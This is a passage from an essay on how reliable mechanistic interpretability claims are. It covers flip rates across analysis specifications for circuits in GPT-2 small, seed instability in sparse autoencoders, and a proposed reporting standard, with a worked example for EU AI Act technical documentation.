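Mahale applied this method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using a software library that Miller and colleagues released. The grid had seven preregistered axes: seven discovery objectives, seven ablations, four corruptions, four outcome measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Two of the ablations never use the corrupted prompt, so Mahale paired only the other five with the four corruptions. This gave 22 combinations of ablation and corruption instead of 28, and 18,480 specifications in total. One discovery objective crashed on every run because of an error in the library, which reduced the total to 15,840.

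Published code drew a conclusion from each circuit by labelling the layers that dominated it (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale wrote the labels as statements that a company could file in the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act. A language model could have written them more fluently, but variation in its output would have been mixed with variation between the circuits.

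Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim. The flip rate was 73.2%, where the maximum for nine kinds of claim is 89%. The modal share was 41.1%, about half of what Mahale's loosest acceptance threshold required. The two most common claims, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", differ in both layer and size. With the size labels removed, early layers had 47.9% of the claims, late layers 43.6% and middle layers 8.5%, and the flip rate was 57.3%.

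Fixing any single axis helped only a little:

| Axis held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Outcome measure | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Changing the seed redrew the sample of prompts, which hardly affected the claims. An analyst who varied only the seed would have missed almost all of the disagreement.

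The circuits and the claims were most sensitive to different analysis choices. The combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the outcome measure for only 0.7%. Yet fixing the outcome measure reduced the flip rate more than four times as much as fixing the ablation.

Mahale calls the 73.2% flip rate a lower bound for the field because the library lacks some defensible methods, including optimal ablation, but adding a method that mostly agreed with the majority would lower the rate. Mahale has preregistered a repeat of the analysis on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

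### Discarded runs and circuit size

In 52.3% of the specifications, no circuit met the threshold for its outcome measure, so there was nothing to label. The losses were very uneven:

| Outcome measure | Specifications discarded |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the circuit) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (the effect of keeping only the circuit) | 77.9% |

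Comprehensiveness was meant to supply a quarter of the results but supplied 52%, so the flip rate and modal share give it about twice the intended weight. The most common claim's share falls from 41.1% to 19.6% when it is calculated over all of Mahale's runs, including the discarded ones. Discarded runs are relevant to how published circuits are produced, because an analyst whose settings gave no circuit would probably change them until one appeared.

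Circuit size causes a larger problem. It was a result of each run, not a setting, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. Mahale compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
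| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the circuits with at least 5,000 edges got the same label. The counts imply that this label was "early layers, distributed", so these 2,692 circuits account for 87% of the instances of the most common claim. Comparing "early" with "late" therefore largely means comparing very large circuits with very small ones. The two leading claims may both be true of the circuits they describe, although Mahale says that they contradict each other. A model's ten most important edges could lie in late layers even if a circuit with a third of the model's edges is weighted towards the early layers.

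When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is the fairest single figure for disagreement about location, but it includes the largest circuits, which never disagreed. Without them, the rate is about 45%, calculated from the counts by size. Those counts keep the size labels, but this makes little difference once size is fixed. An analyst who reports a small or medium circuit should therefore expect a flip rate above 27.1%.

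Holding circuit size fixed also reversed the comparison with random circuits. Across all sizes, the discovered circuits were less stable, with a flip rate of 73.2% compared with 67.7% for random circuits. At fixed size they were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. A random draw of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP, so it always gets the same label, which lowered the overall flip rate for random circuits. The fixed-size result suggests that circuit discovery finds something about the model. But the random circuits with 1,000 edges agreed perfectly while containing no information about the task, so agreement between specifications is not by itself a sign that the conclusion is right.

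### Many explanations under one setting

Mahale's circuits differed because the settings differed, but many explanations can also meet a single fixed standard. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

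They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that, under intervention, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation.

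The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit readings was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model is trained on far more tasks but is also far larger, so we can't predict from these results how many explanations it would have.

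In such cases the explanation is not identifiable: even unlimited data would not determine a single explanation. A circuit can also be unstable because the analyst used too few prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by drawing 100 new samples of prompts, with replacement, from each original set and repeating the circuit search on every sample. They did this for three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. On average, two circuits for the same model and task shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either.

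An edge's measured effect varies a lot between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Using more prompts would reduce the resulting uncertainty in an edge's average effect, but would not remove the ties in the XOR network.

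Méloux and colleagues also tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, using a task in which it must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the seven resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of prompts, so there was little reason to prefer one of them based on performance. But their edges differed considerably. The circuit nearest the middle of the group had 28 edges, while another had 10 and shared only 3 with it. An overlap score exaggerates this difference because the circuits are different sizes, and the score would be only 36% even if all 10 edges were among the 28.

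### Dictionaries from different seeds

The random seed mattered little in Mahale's study, but it can matter a lot when researchers attribute an output to learned features instead of heads or neurons. They get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoder's starting weights are random, so the seed is one of the settings.

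Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They matched features across each pair to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The autoencoders shared 30% of features for a dictionary of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller dictionary on Pythia 160M. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Many of the unshared features still had clear interpretations, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily reappear under another seed.

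Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were smaller and they compared only decoder directions, so the difference between this figure and the 42% for Pythia doesn't show that GPT-2 is more stable. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or almost none. Removing unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

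The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of the activation space in every run. Two dictionaries can describe the same region without sharing any features:

| Dictionary | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Seed 2 | (1, 2, 2)/3 | (2, 1, −2)/3 | (2, −2, 1)/3 |

Both sets span all of three-dimensional space, but no feature from one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature from the other, so the 0.7 rule counts no features as shared. Attribution to a single feature would therefore depend on the seed, but attribution to the whole region would not.

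### Could different circuits be one mechanism?

The same may be true of circuits. If a model can route the same computation along several paths, a search may keep a different path each time, and low overlap would then be weak evidence about the mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, where the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They replaced the letters with words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a fifth, mixed set. Three searches per set on each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

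Circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their edges on average, depending on the model, and each band had some edges found in no other band's circuits. If the edges unique to a band, such as rare words, were specialized for it, they should help only with that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's unique edges to the edges that all the circuits shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, other bands gained 81–97% as much as the edges' own band.

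They also checked that the test could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on the first token. Edges found for one rule did not help with the other. The test therefore works at least in a simple case, and its result for word frequency is good evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism.

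Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study did not behave alike. On average, two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether an example came out right. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. If each circuit is right on 72% of examples, $p_e$ is 0.72² + 0.28², or 0.597. An observed agreement of 0.603 then gives a kappa of 0.015, the value Mahale found. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, so knowing where one circuit failed barely helped predict where another would.

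This reply shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable on every example, but they could still share a mechanism. Each could keep most of it and lose a different part, and so fail on different examples. Correcting for chance agreement also weakens some of the opposing evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, above the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Those circuits were right on 88–96% of examples, so they would agree on about 79–92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The team's test of moving edges between bands is much stronger evidence, and running it on Mahale's circuits would help settle the dispute.

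The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words but kept the ablation and outcome measure the same. The closest equivalents in Mahale's grid are the prompt variant and the seed, and fixing either one barely changed the flip rate. Both results fit the view that changing the prompts mostly changes which edges the search keeps, while changing how importance is measured can change the conclusion.

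Even if all of Mahale's circuits shared a mechanism, a reader would still locate it in the early layers under some specifications and in the late layers under others. The mistake would then be using a circuit's layers to describe where the mechanism is.

### Should different questions give different answers?

The other objection is that many of these specifications were not meant to agree. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims about a circuit, and zero ablation and mean ablation remove different things. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point that when prompts are corrupted with noise, the strength of the noise determines whether the analysis tests which components respond to small disturbances or to large ones.

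This explains much of Mahale's result. Fixing the outcome measure lowered the flip rate by 14 percentage points, while fixing the seed, which does not change the question, lowered it by less than 0.1. The 73.2% is therefore closer to the chance that two analysts would make different statements if neither said which question they had asked, and is not the rate at which analysts make mistakes. The 59.4% and 27.1% figures are closer to the rate of disagreement about a single question, but neither was computed with the outcome measure, ablation, corruption and circuit size all fixed.

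Suppose that the logit difference and probability answer different questions in the earlier example with ten specifications. The logit-difference finding is then stable, with a flip rate of 0, but the probability finding is not, with a flip rate of 0.7. The overall flip rate of 0.6 would hide the stable finding. Running a separate multiverse analysis for each question avoids this.

Steegen et al. accept that options are not always interchangeable, and that variation in results is uninformative when one option is clearly right. But they want researchers to include every plausible option, not just the most plausible one. The two positions are compatible if analysts decide which settings define the question before running the analysis. Otherwise, they can dismiss any unwelcome result as the answer to a different question.

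## What to report so that others can judge robustness

Deciding in advance which settings define the question helps readers only if the paper reports that decision and the results under the other settings. A paper that gives one set of settings and one result leaves out both. Most existing proposals for better reporting cover either the settings or the stability of the result.

### Stating the settings

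Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that attribute an output to inputs:

- The question: the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the reference.
- The method: the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold (such as completeness), and the approximation error.
- The evidence: a sanity check (such as whether the scores change when the model's weights are random), a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

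The example entry, for an imaginary credit-risk model with 14 inputs, takes only a few lines. It lists the marginal rule and 1,000 reference rows, and includes a warning that two of the inputs, income and the debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71. A reader still can't tell whether the conditional rule would rank the inputs differently, because no item requires the result under another defensible setting. The stability item mostly covers small changes to the input.

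The example also includes the claim "no sampling error", which is true only for those 1,000 rows. Another 1,000 could give different scores, so an analyst can complete the whole checklist and still overlook a setting that matters.

The checklist doesn't cover internal mechanisms, but the same reasoning applies to them. Hu and colleagues start their account of inference from this principle, that what researchers observe depends partly on how they measure it, so the measurement choices are part of the evidence. They don't propose a reporting format.

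Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who make causal claims, such as that an attention head moves a name into place, to list the assumptions under which their experiment establishes the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, also found no such section, though some of its other counts depended on the coding rules.

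### Stating how much the result depends on them

Mahale proposes a protocol for companies that file an interpretability claim with a regulator:

1. List the settings and the defensible values of each, with a citation for every value.
2. Publish fixed code that turns each result into a conclusion.
3. Calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
4. Accept the claim if the modal share is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance.
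5. Report both numbers, the discard rate for each value of each setting, and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

A tolerance of 20% requires a modal share of 0.80, and a tolerance of 10% requires 0.90. The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is right.

The rule needs some repairs, though. Read literally, step 4 tests the most common claim, so a company could file a minority claim and pass. It should test the share of the claim that the company files. A company can also raise the share by making its claim vaguer, since "some of the layers matter" would hold under almost any setting. (Vagueness has limits: even a statement with only two possible versions reached just 73% in Mahale's study.)

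The five steps also don't require the company to list its settings in advance. Mahale did so, publishing a dated plan and drafting an abstract for each possible outcome. A log recorded every later change and whether it came before or after the affected result. The protocol should include these precautions.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) offers a lighter checklist, based on a study of automatic scores for the interpretability of learned features. One language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, and another scores the description. Average scores were mostly stable. But when the researchers drew new examples from the same text, three of the four scores gave top-ten lists of features that overlapped with the previous lists about as much as random lists would.

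Van der Ben and colleagues ask authors to report the text, how they chose examples, the number of independent draws, the model that writes the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. Authors who use a single draw should say so. One of the researchers' two suggested tests requires the top lists to overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This is easy to pass, because with 250 features, two lists of ten need to share only one feature. The researchers describe passing as a minimum condition, not proof that the scores are valid.

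### Letting other people check

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same network behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and turn recurring advice into guidelines. They also propose software that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warns anyone following the claim when one of those fails.

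They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the corrupted prompts, reproduce the main plots with new random seeds, and find no problems. Then they replace the study's outcome measure, the probability of "urgent", with a logit difference. Several components that had seemed important now have little effect or a negative one, and the auditors reject the study's claim.

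Reproducing the plots could not have revealed the conflict between the two measures, because the reproduction used the same measure as the original study. But the logit difference can mislead too, so it may be too early to reject the claim. The auditors should first check the logit of "urgent" itself. If the original study had reported both measures, readers would have seen the conflict without an audit.

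### A combined standard

The standard below combines these proposals and adds the repairs. It is itself only a proposal, which nobody has tested or adopted.

| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact claim | The model version, the task, the conclusion, and the rule that assigns every result to a conclusion | A vague claim can't fail |
| 2. Settings and reasons | Every setting in the main analysis, including software defaults, and why the analyst chose it | To reproduce the result |
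| 3. Settings fixed by the question | The values that the question requires, with an argument for each | To stop analysts dismissing unwelcome results later |
| 4. Alternatives tried | The other values, the combinations run, and anything that all the runs had in common | To see how wide the search was |
| 5. Agreement | The count for each conclusion, the share that supports the claim, and the flip rate | To judge how much the claim depends on the open settings |
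| 6. Failed or discarded runs | The number, the settings and the cause | Failures can hide disagreement |
| 7. Reversals | The settings that change the conclusion | To know when not to rely on the claim |
| 8. Fixed in advance | A dated plan, and later changes with their timing | To separate planned tests from choices made after seeing results |

For exploratory work, the analyst can report the claim, the main settings, and the number of other settings tried, including failures, in one paragraph. The analyst also changes one open setting, preferably the one most likely to overturn the result, and reports what happened. An analyst who tried only one specification says so. A modal share is unnecessary because it means little with three or four runs.

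The full version is for legal filings and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use). It contains all eight items, plus the code and raw results. The company sets the tolerance before the runs, based on how much harm a wrong explanation could do. Someone outside the company can also add settings to the grid.

### A filled-in example with 24 specifications

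Suppose a company sells a language model that screens nursing job applications and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant has a valid licence. The company wants to file a claim that the attention heads carrying the licence information are mainly in the last third of the model's layers.

The question fixes the outcome measure as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". It doesn't fix the replacement for ablated components, the search method, the circuit size or the exact wording of the prompts. Three replacements, two search methods, two sizes and two wordings give 24 specifications:

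| Replacement | Search method | Late layers | Middle layers | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Both methods | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted constant | Both methods | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from a random application | Attribution patching | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from a random application | The same, with integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The company's report could then read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
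| 1. Exact claim | In version 1.0, the heads that carry the licence information are mainly in the last third of the layers. The third with the most heads in the circuit decides the label. |
| 2. Settings and reasons | Main analysis: mean replacement, to remove what varies between applications; integrated gradients, to avoid relying on the gradient at one point; 200 edges; first wording. |
| 3. Settings fixed by the question | The logit difference between "yes" and "no", because the claim concerns that choice. Prompts are nursing applications, because the product handles nothing else. |
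| 4. Alternatives tried | Three replacements, two search methods, circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and two wordings. All runs used the same 500 applicants. |
| 5. Agreement | 18 late, 4 middle. Share 0.82, or 0.75 with failures in the total. Flip rate 0.31. |
| 6. Failed or discarded runs | Two circuits of 100 edges, found with resampling and integrated gradients, kept less than half of the logit difference. |
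| 7. Reversals | Resampling with ordinary attribution patching always gave the middle layers. |
| 8. Fixed in advance | The grid, the label rule, the failure rule and a 20% tolerance. No later changes. |

Of the 22 runs that produced a conclusion, 18 support the claim, a share of 18/22 = 0.82. That passes a 20% tolerance but fails a 10% one. Including the two failed runs in the total lowers the share to 18/24 = 0.75, which fails both. Even if both failed runs had supported the claim, the share would be 20/24 = 0.83, so the claim can't pass at 10%. At 20%, the verdict depends on how the company treats the two failed runs.

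Mahale's formula leaves out failed runs. For a filing, it is safer to require a pass with failed runs included, because otherwise a stricter failure rule can improve the score. If the company had also counted the four middle-layer circuits as failures, the share excluding failures would have risen from 18/22 to 18/18, while the share of all runs would have stayed at 18/24. The company should report why runs failed as well as how many did, because a software crash is weaker evidence against a claim than a circuit that doesn't work.

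The table of results is more useful than either share. All 16 runs with a mean or a fitted constant agree, while the resampled runs split by search method. Both search methods estimate the same effects, so the company could patch the disputed heads exactly and see which estimate is closer. If integrated gradients is closer, the company has a good reason to drop ordinary attribution patching. Dropping it would leave 12 runs, of which 10 support the claim and 2 failed, for a share of 0.83 with failures included. The claim would then pass at 20%, but the company would have to report under item 8 that it dropped those runs after seeing their results.

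### The EU's documentation duty

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applications, must draw up documentation before selling a system or putting it into use, and must keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 11*, amended text). This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

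The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. The items of the combined standard could support several of them:

| What Annex IV asks for | Items that could support it |
|---|---|
| The general logic of the system, and its key design choices with their rationale and assumptions | 1, 2 and 3 |
| An assessment of the technical measures that help the system's users interpret its outputs | 1 and 7 |
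| Testing procedures, metrics, test logs, and dated and signed test reports | 4, 5, 6 and 8 |

This matching is an interpretation. Annex IV doesn't mention attributions or circuits, or ask a company to repeat an analysis under other settings. It asks for the rationale and assumptions behind the system's design, not behind the analysis of a circuit. Lan and colleagues also point out that, according to guidance on the Act, the required level of transparency isn't clearly set.

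A company that chooses to describe the general logic with a circuit must still give authorities enough information to assess the description. Article 11 requires documentation that provides the necessary information "in a clear and comprehensive form". An official who reads only "late layers" cannot know that four of the company's own runs gave the middle layers.

The location claim may also be the wrong thing to file. An employer mainly needs to know whether the model uses the licence at all, and the company can test that by changing the licence in an application and checking whether the answer changes. This test doesn't require a circuit, so the company doesn't have to choose a replacement.

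Recording the model version also helps keep the documentation up to date. If the company retrains the model, its 24 results describe the old version, and it should repeat at least the runs that came closest to changing the verdict. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form for their documentation, but even on that form, the number of failed runs and the settings that reversed the claim would take only a couple of lines.

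### Cost and timing

One objection is that few teams have the resources to repeat a large analysis many times. Mahale replies that measuring agreement takes little compute compared with the sweep that produced the circuits. But an analyst who would otherwise have run one specification must now run the whole sweep, which takes most of the compute.

Reusing searches across specifications reduces the computation needed. Mahale's 15,840 specifications came from 1,320 circuit searches, because each search could be used with four outcome measures and three thresholds. In the nursing study, the analyst could take both circuit sizes from one ranked list of edges, so 24 specifications would need only 12 searches.

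If the grid is still too large to run in full, the analyst can run a random sample of it. If 82% of a large grid supports a claim, the estimate from a sample of 100 will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish 82% support from 80%, but it easily distinguishes 82% from 41%. The sample must be random, because otherwise the result would again depend on which specifications the analyst chose.

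Checking other people's work also takes time. *The Story is Not the Science* proposes AI agents that evaluate interpretability research by examining its code and data alongside the paper. Such agents could make it easier to rerun a reported grid or try a missing setting, if researchers release the necessary code and data.

Others object that the field is too young or changes too fast for standards. Lan and colleagues answer that particular tools may disappear while general approaches such as activation patching remain, and they want guidelines that researchers can keep revising. That is a reasonable answer for disclosure, since listing settings and failures doesn't require any particular method. It is less convincing for a fixed pass mark, because nobody has shown that claims with a share above 0.80 are reliable enough for any particular decision.

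### Padding the grid

An acceptance rule gives companies a reason to add settings that agree with them. In the nursing study, the company could add a slightly different mean, taken over a few more applications. Each near-copy would add eight runs that support the claim:

| Near-copies of the mean | Share without failures | Share with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18/22 = 0.82 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 26/30 = 0.87 | 26/32 = 0.81 |
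| 3 | 42/46 = 0.91 | 42/48 = 0.88 |

One near-copy is enough to pass the 20% tolerance when failures are included, and three are enough to pass the 10% tolerance when failures are excluded. Mahale requires a citation for every value, but that wouldn't prevent this, because published studies could have used each version.

A better defence is to group similar values and give each group equal weight. All versions of the mean would form one group, with a share of 1. The fitted constant would form another, also with a share of 1, and resampling a third, with a share of 2/8 = 0.25. Their average is 0.75 however many near-copies the company adds. The grouping is a judgement too, so the company should choose the groups before the runs and publish the ungrouped counts.

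Weak settings are harder to spot. Very large circuits can get the same label whatever the model does, as Mahale's random circuits of 1,000 edges did. The company should apply its label rule to random circuits of the same size, and exclude any size at which those random circuits nearly always get the label it wants to file. A critic could also add poor settings to discredit a sound claim, so an outside reviewer should have to justify additions in the same way as the company.

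### When every setting shares a flaw

Different settings can also agree on a false conclusion. Suppose that the test applications with a licence are all one line longer than those without. The model might answer from the length, and all 24 specifications could then agree on the location of heads that detect length. The company would report a share of 1 for a false claim about licences. Running more replacements or search methods on the same 500 applications wouldn't reveal the error.

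Item 4 is therefore to report what all the runs had in common. Here they all used the same set of applicants, so the company should write new applications of equal length and repeat some of the runs with them. Lin and Liu want this kind of test, which checks an assumption the causal claim depends on. Such a test would also have helped in the study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where every robustness check used noise.

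Lan and colleagues recommend checks in which the explanation should fail, such as shuffling the labels or randomising the model's weights. If the search still finds a convincing "licence circuit" in a model with random weights, the search's agreement across settings is not evidence about licences.

A completed checklist has the same weakness. Lan and colleagues built a simple tool in which a language model reads a written explanation and looks for evidence on ten points. A toy account of the indirect object circuit passed eight but failed on repeated seeds and on ties during the search. The tool checks only whether the text presents evidence, so a well-written account of a flawed experiment could pass all ten. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of rigour.

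A share of 0.82 means that 82% of the completed specifications gave the same conclusion, not that the conclusion has an 82% chance of being true. Mahale calculates no p-values across the specifications because they are a grid that somebody designed. A filing should give the counts first, as "18 of 24 runs supported the claim, 4 contradicted it and 2 failed", and put the list of shared assumptions beside them.
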